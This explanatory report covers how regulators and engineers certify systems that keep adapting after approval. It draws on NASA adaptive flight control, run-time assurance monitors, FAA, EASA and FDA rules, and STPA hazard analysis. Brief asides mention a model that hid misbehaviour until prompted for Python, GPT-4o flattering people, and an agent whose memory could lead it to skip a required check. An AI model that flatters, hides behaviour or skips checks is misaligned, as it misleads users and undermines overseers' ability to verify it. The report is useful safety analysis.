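Certification assumes that development ends before operation begins. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a survey of adaptive and AI algorithms for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) at Rockwell Collins and Smart Information Flow Technologies identified the certification gaps for each kind of algorithm. They wrote that current processes are based on the idea that developers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Rushby (2008),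 in *Runtime Certification*, observed that certifiers expect to examine the software, its context and all the supporting evidence in final form, whereas an adaptive system may create or modify functions while it runs.

A trained neural network is hard to certify for a different reason, because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Its weights can stay fixed, so a tester can run the same test twice and get the same answer. An agent with a large network and a growing store of notes has both problems, since its weights can't be traced and its notes can change its answer to the same test.

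### Scheduling gains instead of learning them

Airliners get much of the benefit of adaptation without learning by using gain scheduling, in which the flight computer looks up a set of gains in a table. The controller is fixed at any one flight condition, so engineers can check each set of gains in simulation and in flight. Jacklin thought that a table with a fine enough grid could handle virtually any conditions that engineers can define in advance.

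Designers can't define every kind of damage in advance. A control surface may jam at any angle, and a wing may lose any part of its area. Rushby's slides, *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, list damage and unexpected attitudes, such as inverted flight, as reasons to want adaptation. They also list two less dramatic reasons, finding the most efficient trim for a particular aircraft and reducing the work of gain scheduling. A simple backup helps more with some of these uses than with others, as the arithmetic below will show.

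### What NASA learned from simulated damage

In 2006 NASA let a neural network learn in flight on a modified F-15, as part of its Intelligent Flight Control System project. The main controller used a stored model of the aircraft to calculate how to follow a reference model. The network added a correction for errors in the stored model, and a stability proof guaranteed that the network's weights and the tracking error would stay bounded. NASA confined the tests to a limited part of the aircraft's range of speeds and altitudes.

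Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes tests in which engineers used the control system to imitate damage. In some tests they held one stabilator, a moving horizontal tail surface, in a fixed position. In others they abruptly made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Pilots flew with and without the network. Adaptation improved the destabilised aircraft's stability margins.

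Bosworth reported in a summary of the F-15 flights that the network's weights moved in the right direction and that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning. The engineers had put a dead zone in front of the network, so it ignored small errors. The only safety disengagements followed very aggressive inputs by the pilots. A short test could still miss a slow drift like the one in the last section, which took half an hour to become dangerous.

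Two results surprised the team. The real aircraft was more stable than the aerodynamic model predicted, so the simulated damage was milder than planned and the test easier. With the jammed stabilator, adaptation made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the motion and make it worse. Bosworth attributed this to an interaction between the pilot's adaptation and the system's. The proof in the last section assumes that the pilot's command is independent of the aircraft's motion, but a real pilot responds to what the aircraft just did. With the network engaged, the pilot and the network were adjusting to each other, so a proof about the network alone doesn't cover the two together.

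NASA later used an F/A-18 to find out how complex an adaptive controller needs to be. The simplest version had one adaptive parameter for pitch and one for roll. A second used a more elaborate update rule, and a third added another parameter to each axis. Two pilots flew all three with simulated failures that either destabilised the aircraft or made pitch and roll interfere with each other. Handling generally improved with complexity, but complexity usually makes verification harder, so designers have to weigh better handling against the extra verification work.

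One adaptive controller has gone beyond the experimental stage, as part of the baseline flight control design of NASA's Space Launch System (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall). A conventional gain-scheduled controller provides the main control, and the adaptive part adjusts its response. *In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode* (Gilligan, VanZwieten and colleagues, 2015) reports a test in which an F/A-18 flew with the rocket's algorithm and a structural vibration that engineers had deliberately made unstable. NASA's acceptance of the design is a precedent, though NASA both developed and judged it, and the rocket doesn't need a civil aircraft certificate.

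In 2022 and 2023 the U.S. Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also used agents that had learned in simulators to fly the X-62A, a modified F-16. Some of the flights were practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were aboard, and the aircraft's monitors disconnect experimental software when a flight passes preset limits, which test engineers call a safety trip.

### A simple controller that can take over

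Run-time assurance turns that kind of protection into an argument for safety. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple backup that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. A monitor decides which of them controls the aircraft. The steps repeat many times a second:

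1. The monitor reads the state of the aircraft.
2. It calculates the worst state the complex controller could cause before the next check.
3. If the backup could recover from that state, the complex controller keeps control.
4. If not, the backup takes over now.
5. The complex controller gets control back only when the aircraft is well inside the limits, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

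The unstable aircraft from the last section, x′ = 2x + u, shows where the switching condition comes from. Suppose x must stay between −4 and 4, and the control surfaces limit u to between −10 and 10. The backup is u = −4x, cut off at those limits. At x = 4 it commands −10, so x′ = 8 − 10 = −2 and x moves back toward 0. The backup can therefore recover from any permitted state.

The worst a faulty complex controller can do at a positive x is to command +10 until the next check, T seconds later. By then x has grown to (x + 5)e^(2T) − 5. This has to be no more than 4, so the backup must take over when

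|x| > 9e^(−2T) − 5

| Time between checks | Backup takes over when \|x\| exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | 2.37 |
| 0.2 s | 1.03 |
| 0.3 s | no safe value |

With checks 0.3 seconds apart, the complex controller could wreck the aircraft before the next check, even from level flight, so it could never be given control.

A command limiter reduces the harm that one bad command can do. If the complex controller is limited to commands between −2 and 2, then with checks every 0.1 seconds the backup does not need to take over until |x| exceeds 3.09. But the complex controller can no longer correct a large disturbance, because once x is above 1, the aircraft's tendency to diverge, 2x, exceeds the largest command the controller is allowed.

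All this depends on the monitor's model of the aircraft. If the hidden lag from the last section delays the backup's command by about an eighth of a second, the threshold for checks every 0.1 seconds falls from 2.37 to roughly 0.7. Damage is a worse problem. Suppose it changes the aircraft to x′ = 12x + u. At x = 0.5 the backup commands −2, so x′ = 6 − 2 = 4 and the aircraft diverges. An adaptive controller that had reached a gain of 13 would command −6.5 and bring it back. Switching to the backup at that point, perhaps because of a false alarm, would remove the only controller of the two that could fly the aircraft. The monitor, still using a model of the undamaged aircraft, would otherwise not switch until |x| passed 2.37. By then neither controller could save the aircraft, because beyond |x| = 0.83 even full control can't stop it from diverging.

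Run-time assurance suits a controller that learns to save fuel, because the backup controller can always do the essential job. It is much less suited to a controller that learns to fly a damaged aircraft, because engineers verified the backup for an undamaged one.

The FAA intends to investigate run-time assurance and has asked whether the monitor's model is right, why the secondary system is only a backup if it can guarantee safety, and how confident anyone can be in that guarantee. The usual answer to the second question is that the backup is safe but performs worse. The damaged aircraft shows that the backup's guarantee may also cover fewer conditions than it appears to.

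Wilkinson and colleagues combined monitors with most of the fixes that control theorists had devised since the X-15. They used an adaptive flight controller as their example and set five safety objectives for it.

| Objective | Means proposed |
| --- | --- |
| The adaptation is stable and settles | A mathematical proof before flight, with its assumptions stated |
| It remains so in flight | Limits on inputs and learned values; monitors that trigger recovery if an assumption fails |
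| It controls the aircraft only when appropriate | Health monitoring that engages and disengages it |
| Switching it on or off causes no jolt | A gradual fade between controllers |
| It does not learn from noise | A dead band, or learning only when the signals vary enough |

Wilkinson and colleagues wanted developers to rely more on analysis and simulation than on testing, and particularly on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design has a property for all inputs. DO-178C has supplements that allow this. But the researchers also needed a way to divide the learned values into a manageable number of classes and to measure how completely the tests had covered them. Neither technique existed, and some modelling tools were also missing. They lacked the resources to finish assessing DO-178C's objectives, so the table is a research plan, and no applicant has shown that it is enough.

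### The rules for machine learning

In August 2024, the FAA published its first plan for AI in aircraft, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It distinguishes "learned AI", which is trained beforehand and stays static in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation. The two need different assurance methods because nobody can qualify each version of a system that keeps changing, so its safety case has to cover the learning process itself.

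The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, though it needs new methods of showing compliance. Developers may record data in service and train an improved version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance before use, which limits how often they can update the system. The FAA uses its monitoring of aircraft in service to handle operating conditions that move outside the range the developers originally considered. The newer collision-avoidance systems for airliners, known as ACAS X, already use risk models built with machine learning.

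Learning AI is "a lower priority". The FAA thought that harmonised methods for high-criticality learned systems might be possible in three to five years, and expected learning systems to remain at the discovery stage for more than three. That puts them in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. They might need new regulations, such as active monitoring of performance or certification that operators have to renew. (Medical regulators have taken another route and can approve a plan of future changes in advance.)

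The FAA classifies AI by whether the algorithm is under the designer's direct control, which it calls learned AI, or adapts in operation. An agent with frozen weights would count as learned if it started every task from the same state. If the agent writes to a memory and reads it back, the whole system adapts in operation, even though its network doesn't. A model that a company retrains every few hours is still learned AI, but under the FAA's rule the company would have to repeat the safety assurance for each release.

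The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along with its rules. The 283-page second issue of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works together with one (Level 2), but not a controller that acts alone. It applies to models that developers freeze before approval and excludes learning in operation.

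EASA published a regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA hopes the same framework will later serve other areas of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers the same two levels and includes supervised and unsupervised learning. Those terms describe how developers train a model, so they don't settle whether it may keep learning in service. The proposal is a general framework, and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply it to particular parts of aviation.

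Developers would also need a technical standard describing how to comply. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE have had a joint committee working on one since 2019. EUROCAE opened the draft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, for comment in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In August 2025 the two organizations were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE also plans to analyze the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning and aims to finish by June 2027. Reinforcement learning needs this separate analysis even though developers can do it entirely in a simulator and then freeze the result, so a standard for learning in flight is probably some years further off.

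### Whether the benefit is worth the risk

The best argument for allowing a learning controller is that it could save an aircraft that no fixed controller can fly. Jacklin makes the best argument against it, which is that a system able to make rapid changes to a damaged aircraft can also make a healthy one unflyable. Which argument is stronger depends on how often each outcome occurs, and healthy aircraft make vastly more flights than damaged ones.

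A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. Suppose damage that a fixed controller can't handle occurs once in 100 million flight hours, and a learning controller would save the aircraft half the time. If the learning controller also destroyed a healthy aircraft once in 10 million hours, it would destroy 20 aircraft for each one it saved. To save more aircraft than it destroyed, it would have to cause fewer than one loss in 200 million hours.

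Engaging the learning controller only after damage is detected changes how many aircraft it loses and saves. Suppose the damage detector gives one false alarm per million hours, and the controller loses one healthy aircraft in every thousand false alarms. It then destroys one aircraft per billion hours and saves five. But the argument for using the controller now depends on the detector, and the controller has to learn quickly during an emergency, having never controlled the aircraft before. Wilkinson and colleagues suggested letting it learn in the background before it takes control.

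FAA policy also makes the designer and maintainer of an AI system responsible for it, because the system itself can't be accountable. The agency even rules out calling AI a copilot. A designer can accept that responsibility for software that behaves as it did in testing, but it is harder to accept for behaviour that emerged on one aircraft after two years in service and may differ from that of every other aircraft in the fleet. If each aircraft learns separately, an investigator who finds a fault in one can't assume that the others have it or that they don't.

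Supporters can argue that if everyone waits for precedents, none will ever be set. In *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009), Rushby argued that standards like DO-178B work well in conservative fields, where they can incorporate lessons from earlier systems, but probably less well in fields that innovate faster than they gain experience. He proposed using a safety case instead, which is an explicit argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommended this approach. A safety case would let an applicant explain why a gain that varies between two verified limits is acceptable, without having to treat the gain as fixed.

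The FAA wants developers to gain experience where a failure does less harm, in experimental aircraft and small drones. NASA has already flown such tests. In *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky used a small-scale model of a transport aircraft to test a robust fixed controller alone and with an adaptive addition. This is also the right comparison for a certifier, because good practice, according to Jacklin, is to use a non-adaptive controller wherever one performs acceptably.

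## How do medical regulators treat algorithms that change after approval?

Aviation authorities have mostly put off the question of how to regulate software that learns in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, took it up in 2019, and Congress changed the law in 2022. Under American law, medical devices can include software that reads scans for signs of cancer or sounds an alarm when a patient's condition worsens. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* puts the number of FDA-authorised AI devices at fewer than 100 in 2018 and more than 1,247 by mid-2025.

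A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model on new patients is often such a change, so a company that retrains monthly might have to apply twelve times a year.

### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so it may give a different result for the same scan in June than it did in January.

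The FDA divided adaptation into learning, when the algorithm works out how to change, and updating, when the new version goes into use. These can happen months apart. For example, a company might collect hospital data all year, retrain in December and release a new locked version in January. The FDA therefore treated locked and continuously learning algorithms as the ends of a spectrum. In practice, authorised algorithms sat near the locked end, and Hogan Lovells' *An intelligent approach for regulating medical device AI* (2019) notes that the agency had not yet authorised any fully adaptive ones.

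The FDA proposed that manufacturers describe future changes when they first apply, in a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, a manufacturer would define a "region of potential changes" around the original device and explain how it would make changes within that region safely. Some changes would be too large for any plan. For example, a company couldn't use one to turn software the FDA had reviewed for managing the healing of scars into software for diagnosing melanoma.

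### What Congress allowed

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, in *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, lets a company change a device without a new application if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't bring a weak device to market by promising that it will improve with more data.

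Section 515C also guards against drift across a series of products. Makers bring most new devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, called the predicate. If a predicate could change under its own plan and still serve as the standard, small differences could build up from one product to the next. The law therefore allows comparison only with the predicate as it was before any changes under its plan. The changed version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later application.

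### The three parts of a plan

The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the version now in force dates from August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the August version set out how the agency would review plans under each of its main application routes. The guidance isn't binding, and an FDA presentation describes the plans as optional.

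The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each change the company intends to make. In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Examples include retraining on data from more patients of the same kind, accepting images from another manufacturer's scanner, and adding an input such as the patient's age.

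The second part is the modification protocol, in which the company explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update for each change. The company also sets the pass mark in advance. If an update fails, the company must record the failure and hold the update back. It may test again if an investigation shows that the cause lay outside the plan. This is reasonable if a server crashed during the test, but a company that looks hard for such causes could give itself several chances to pass.

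The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of each change. It also covers how one change affects another and what happens if the company makes them all.

The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Suppose each update lowers sensitivity, the share of sick patients the device detects, by three percentage points, and the plan allows a loss of up to ten. If the company compares each version only with the previous one, every update passes, and after five updates the device has lost 15 points. If it also compares each version with the original, the fourth update fails because the total loss has reached 12 points. Alaska Airlines had no such fixed reference when it lengthened its lubrication intervals.

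### Automatic updates, and changes outside the plan

The FDA's December 2024 guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), covers "continuous learning", meaning updates that software puts into effect without human review. The FDA will consider plans with automatic updates, though it calls this an evolving area with extra complexity. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go and talk to the agency before applying.

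The plan must also state whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or whether each hospital's copy may adapt to its own patients. The manufacturer has to explain which conditions justify local changes. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will track harm from different updates and whether it can restore an earlier version. If a model is used in two hundred hospitals and each copy adapts separately, the manufacturer has two hundred versions to monitor instead of one, and each version has far fewer patients whose results could reveal a problem.

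A hypothetical example in the guidance shows the limits of a plan. An intensive care alarm detects when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. A retrained version that meets those conditions can go straight into use. If the manufacturer then finds that another retrained version can predict instability before it starts, the company can't advertise or release the improved version for that purpose without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

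The 2019 paper would have let some plans extend a device's use to a new group of patients. The final guidance generally keeps a device within its original indications for use (the conditions and patients it is for), because the FDA finds most such extensions hard to judge in advance. A company that makes a significant change outside its plan, or doesn't follow the plan's protocol, will probably need a new application. If it sells the changed device without one, the FDA can seize the product or go to court.

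### A device that used its plan

Fibresolve is a program that examines chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that doctors find hard to tell apart from some 200 others. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with a plan for later changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan. Staff of IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, co-wrote the paper.

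Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air they can breathe out), and combines the two networks' results. If a patient's breathing measurement is missing, the software uses version 1. The plan's protocol required version 2 to meet the same targets as version 1, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the program correctly clears) above 80%. Version 2 also had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure, after allowing for chance.

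The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPF detected, of 83 patients with it | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Correctly cleared, of 217 without it | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |
| All patients flagged as having IPF | 63 | 63 |

The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues claim only that version 2 is no worse. The lower end of the confidence interval for the change in sensitivity was −1.2 points, well within the ten-point limit. With an equally wide interval, version 2 could have detected about four fewer patients than version 1 and still passed.

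The plan worked as intended, but it allowed only one substantial change, and the right answer was known for every patient. Surgeons had taken tissue from 94.7% of the 300 patients, which is far better evidence than most AI systems get. The test would become less reliable with more updates, because a company that tries ten versions on the same 300 patients will tend to pick versions that happen to suit them. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data.

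The 300 cases come from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018. A comparison on these patients shows that version 2 is about as good as version 1 was, but not whether either still works as well on people scanned this year.

### How many devices have plans

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (one in six) had change plans, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of these devices were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. Manufacturers in nine countries obtained the plans, with 17 going to US companies. Most of these authorisations came before the final guidance, so the share may have risen since.

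A device can have a plan without being adaptive. Fibresolve, for example, has one, but each of its versions is locked. No authorised device appears to retrain itself on patient data and deploy the result without a person approving it. Counting plans can't confirm this, because a plan may allow automatic updates that the manufacturer has not yet switched on. If no such device exists, the FDA's policy on continuous learning has been in place for years without a public test.

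### The European Union and other regulators

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies many AI medical devices as high-risk. Before selling one of these devices, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

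Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, changes to the performance or design of a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the time of the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's approach, but the Act does not set out a three-part plan, so the effect of the rule depends heavily on how assessors interpret "determined in advance". A provider could try to describe a range of performance without listing the updates that might lead to it. If a device also falls under the EU's medical device regulation, the manufacturer must follow that law's rules on changes too.

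Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. Medicine is particularly prone to these loops because doctors act on the software's outputs.

Suppose 30% of patients with a certain pattern of vital signs get much worse without treatment, and an alarm sounds whenever the predicted risk is above 20%. Staff respond to the alarm, and only 10% of these patients get much worse. If the company retrains the model on the hospital's records, the new model predicts a 10% risk for the pattern, and the alarm no longer sounds. Staff stop stepping in, and the rate goes back up to 30%. The next round of retraining switches the alarm on again. Every second model underestimates the risk without treatment, even though the records are accurate. (Bursting in adaptive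 flight controllers has a similar cause.) To avoid the loop, the company would need to record which patients were treated because of the alarm and account for that in training.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

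Other regulators have moved toward the American approach. Japan has let manufacturers obtain approval for planned changes since 2020. In 2023 the UK's medicines and devices regulator joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five guiding principles for change plans. The first is that a plan should be focused and bounded. The principles are not law, so they don't exempt British manufacturers from any legal requirement. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) describes the worldwide adoption of change plans as "burgeoning".

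### Whether to lock a model

The main argument for locking an algorithm is that a clinical trial provides evidence only about the version tested. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. Locking also lets doctors keep using what they have learned about when a program tends to be wrong.

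The argument against locking a model is that it stays the same while everything around it changes. Hospitals buy new scanners, treatments improve, and the patients get older or come from somewhere else. Leveson calls this asynchronous evolution, and here locking causes it. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* makes the related point that one-time validation assumes a system that stays the same throughout its life.

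In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models to predict kidney injury in patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals, then checked each one over the following nine years. All seven still ranked patients well by risk, but the risks they predicted became too high. For example, a model might give a patient a 10% risk when only 5% of such patients develop an injury. This error grew in the ordinary regression models but stayed small in the random forest and neural network models, which are more flexible.

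An engineer can easily correct this kind of decay by rescaling the predicted risks to match recent patients, without changing how the model ranks patients. A manufacturer could easily write that step into a change plan. Some locked models lost little performance over nine years, which also weakens the case for continuous learning.

Sudden changes are harder to handle. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020, after the pandemic changed its mix of patients and the software began raising false alarms. An algorithm that retrained itself might eventually have adjusted, but in the meantime it would have been learning from the records of an overwhelmed hospital, full of patients with a disease that nobody yet knew how to treat. Switching off the alert was probably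 the better choice, and it required only someone who noticed the problem and had the authority to act.

A model can perform worse in a new hospital from the first day, which can later be mistaken for decay. Fibresolve's first version detected 67% of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis cases in its development data and 41% among the 300 later test patients. Some of that gap comes from older or thicker scans, and on the kind of scan it is meant for, it detected 55%. So a hospital that finds a model performing worse than advertised can't conclude that it has deteriorated unless the hospital also measured its performance at the start.

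Locked versions with planned updates seem to me the best of these options for most devices today. They still need monitoring, because an organisation that doesn't measure performance won't know when to update. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, a 2025 FDA draft guidance discusses plans for detecting data drift once a device is in use.

### Could a general agent have a change plan?

A language-model agent with a persistent memory is not locked under the FDA's 2019 definition, even if its weights never change, because what it stores can change its answers to the same input. An agent that uses random sampling is not locked either, though an operator can turn sampling off.

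A plan fits updates to an agent's weights fairly well. The company decides when to release a new version, so it can first run a fixed set of tests and compare the results with those of the last version and the original. Cursor could automate this for its coding agent, even with a release every five hours. The comparison with the original would matter most at that pace, because a loss too small to notice in one release could repeat many times in a week. The tests could still miss hidden misbehaviour, as with the models that looked aligned until a prompt asked for Python.

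An agent's memory is much harder to fit into a plan, because a manufacturer can't list notes the agent hasn't written yet. The FDA also expects a plan to assess how changes would interact, which is hard to do for notes. Three planned changes form three pairs, but a hundred notes form 4,950, before counting larger combinations.

The developer could instead specify the kinds of notes the agent may keep, an approach similar to the FDA's "region of potential changes" and its guardrails for automatic updates. For example, an agent that books hospital appointments might be allowed to save patients' preferred times but not instructions about how to do its job. Software could enforce part of this by giving the agent a form with fixed fields in place of free text. The developer could then test the agent with many combinations of field values, including strange ones, and apply for approval of the whole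 range.

The appointment agent also has an intended use, which a general agent lacks. Fibresolve is meant to help diagnose one disease, so the FDA can judge whether a change keeps it within that purpose. A general agent may edit code and handle a company's refunds on the same day, and its users choose new tasks without asking the developer. Nobody can say which of its changes go beyond its purpose, and no single score shows whether it has become worse.

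The same gap makes it hard to apply the EU's definition of substantial modification, which refers to the intended purpose that the provider assessed. The definition doesn't require that a person make the change, so if an agent in a high-risk use learns to skip a required check, and the provider never planned for that, the change could count as a substantial modification. The provider might not find out, since the note that caused the change may exist only on one customer's server. The Act can also treat a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, but it's unclear whether leaving an agent's memory switched on would count as such a modification.

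## How can hazard analysis cover a controller that changes itself?

Engineers can't list the notes an agent will write, but before it starts work they know how its software saves notes, when it deletes them and how it picks which ones go in the prompt. They can look for hazards in that process. Researchers have begun to adapt STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, to do this, mostly for machines much simpler than language-model agents.

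### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) builds on STAMP, Leveson's accident model. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, teach it in four steps:

1. Define the purpose. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in bad enough conditions.
2. Model the control structure: the controllers, their actions and their feedback.
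3. Identify unsafe control actions. For each action, analysts ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller doesn't take it, takes it, takes it too early or too late, or stops too soon or continues too long.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely.

The Mars Polar Lander shows how the steps fit together. Its engines slowed the descent and had to stop at touchdown. In Thomas's analysis, the unsafe control action is that the computer disables the engines while the spacecraft is in the air, and the safety constraint is that it must not do so. In the loss scenario, the unfolding legs shook the touchdown sensors, so the computer registered a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres up. Engineers had expected the false signals, but nobody had put them in the software requirements.

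Disabling the thrusters in the air is unsafe no matter which program gives the command. The results of the first three steps therefore stay valid when a controller's algorithm changes, as long as the controller has the same actions available. The results of the fourth step are more likely to become invalid, because that step examines why the controller would give an unsafe command.

### Treating the adapting part as a controller

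Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extended STPA to systems that change their own behaviour in use. They divide such a system into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which changes it. The managing system is then another controller, which controls the managed system. This is the adaptation loop described in earlier sections.

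The analysis divides the managing system further, following a common software design. A monitor collects data, an analyser generates possible changes, a planner chooses one and an executor applies it. All four share a store of knowledge, which serves as their process model, and each of them is a controller that can act unsafely. Earlier methods for self-adaptive systems mostly assumed that the managing system carries out its changes as intended, and covered hazards only in the part it manages.

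Analysts then classify each kind of adaptation by what it does to the safety functions when everything works normally.

| Type | What can change | When somebody shows it is safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing that affects a safety function | Not needed |
| I | A safety function, from a fixed list of options | In advance, for all conditions |
| II | A safety function, from a fixed list of options | In advance, for stated conditions that the system checks before each change |
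| III | A safety function, with no list, or options nobody can show to be safe in advance | During operation, for each change |

Under this scheme, an autopilot that looks up its gains in a table performs Type II adaptation, because each set of gains is safe only at its own flight condition. The X-15's adaptive controller would be Type III, because it could set its gain anywhere up to a maximum and nobody had shown that the whole range was safe.

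The type of adaptation determines what analysts have to check. Even a Type 0 adaptation can cause harm if it malfunctions, for example when the software that measures a controller makes so many requests that the controller runs short of processor time. For Type I, they ask whether the system could apply an option that isn't on the list, perhaps because the stored list is corrupt. Type II adds the danger of late or wrong data about current conditions. For Type III, they also ask whether the system might switch to a safe fallback too late or not at all, and whether its goals are out of date or in conflict.

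Diemert and Weber tried the method on a simple water heater example of their own and on two published research systems: a wireless sensor network that reports incidents to security staff, and an unmanned underwater vehicle.

| System | Type | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Sensor network | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
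| Underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

The water heater picks its controller gains from a fixed set based on the water flow. If the monitor is slow to register a change in flow, the system picks gains for the wrong conditions and the water overheats.

In the sensor network, the danger is that the system fails to adapt. Interference stops some devices from transmitting, and the planner needs to choose a new configuration. No configuration satisfies all of its conflicting goals, so it produces no plan. An incident then happens, and the security staff never hear about it.

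The underwater vehicle loses accuracy when it moves too fast for its sensors. One sensor slows down and the monitor correctly records this, but the stored model relating speed to accuracy is wrong, so the vehicle speeds up and collects bad data.

The counts in the table are a poor guide to how dangerous each system is, because Diemert and Weber deliberately stopped at one or two scenarios for each unsafe action. They also didn't test whether their extension finds more than ordinary STPA. They argue that it should do at least as well because it keeps all the original steps, which seems reasonable but is untested.

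### Loops that analysts can overlook

A controller can be adapted by a person instead of by software. In *A Comparison of Hazards and Efficiencies of Conventional and Adaptive Control Algorithms*, Ohrem, Kim and colleagues (2019) applied STPA to two controllers for a pipe carrying mixed oil and gas, where liquid can arrive in hazardous surges. An operator has to retune the conventional controller when conditions change, while the adaptive one needs tuning only once. Ohrem and colleagues point out that fewer interactions with the operator may mean fewer hazards, but that the adaptive controller's complexity may introduce new ones. In Diemert and Weber's terms, the operator who retunes the conventional controller is its managing system. Removing an agent's memory also leaves the adapting to a person, who has to rewrite the agent's instructions whenever the rules change and can forget to do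 so.

Training is also an adaptation loop. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and all but two modelled only the system in operation. Such an analysis would have had trouble explaining why GPT-4o began to flatter people, since the likely cause lay in its training. The survey proposes DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for preparing data, training and testing, with the developers as controllers. DeepSTPA also models the layers inside the network.

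Analysts can't read a trained network's reasons for acting, which makes the fourth step of STPA difficult. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) replaced much of that step with experiments. They trained a simulated delivery drone by reinforcement learning, divided its mission into phases and tested how the drone avoided obstacles in different winds.

| Wind (metres per second) | Flights that succeeded |
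| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

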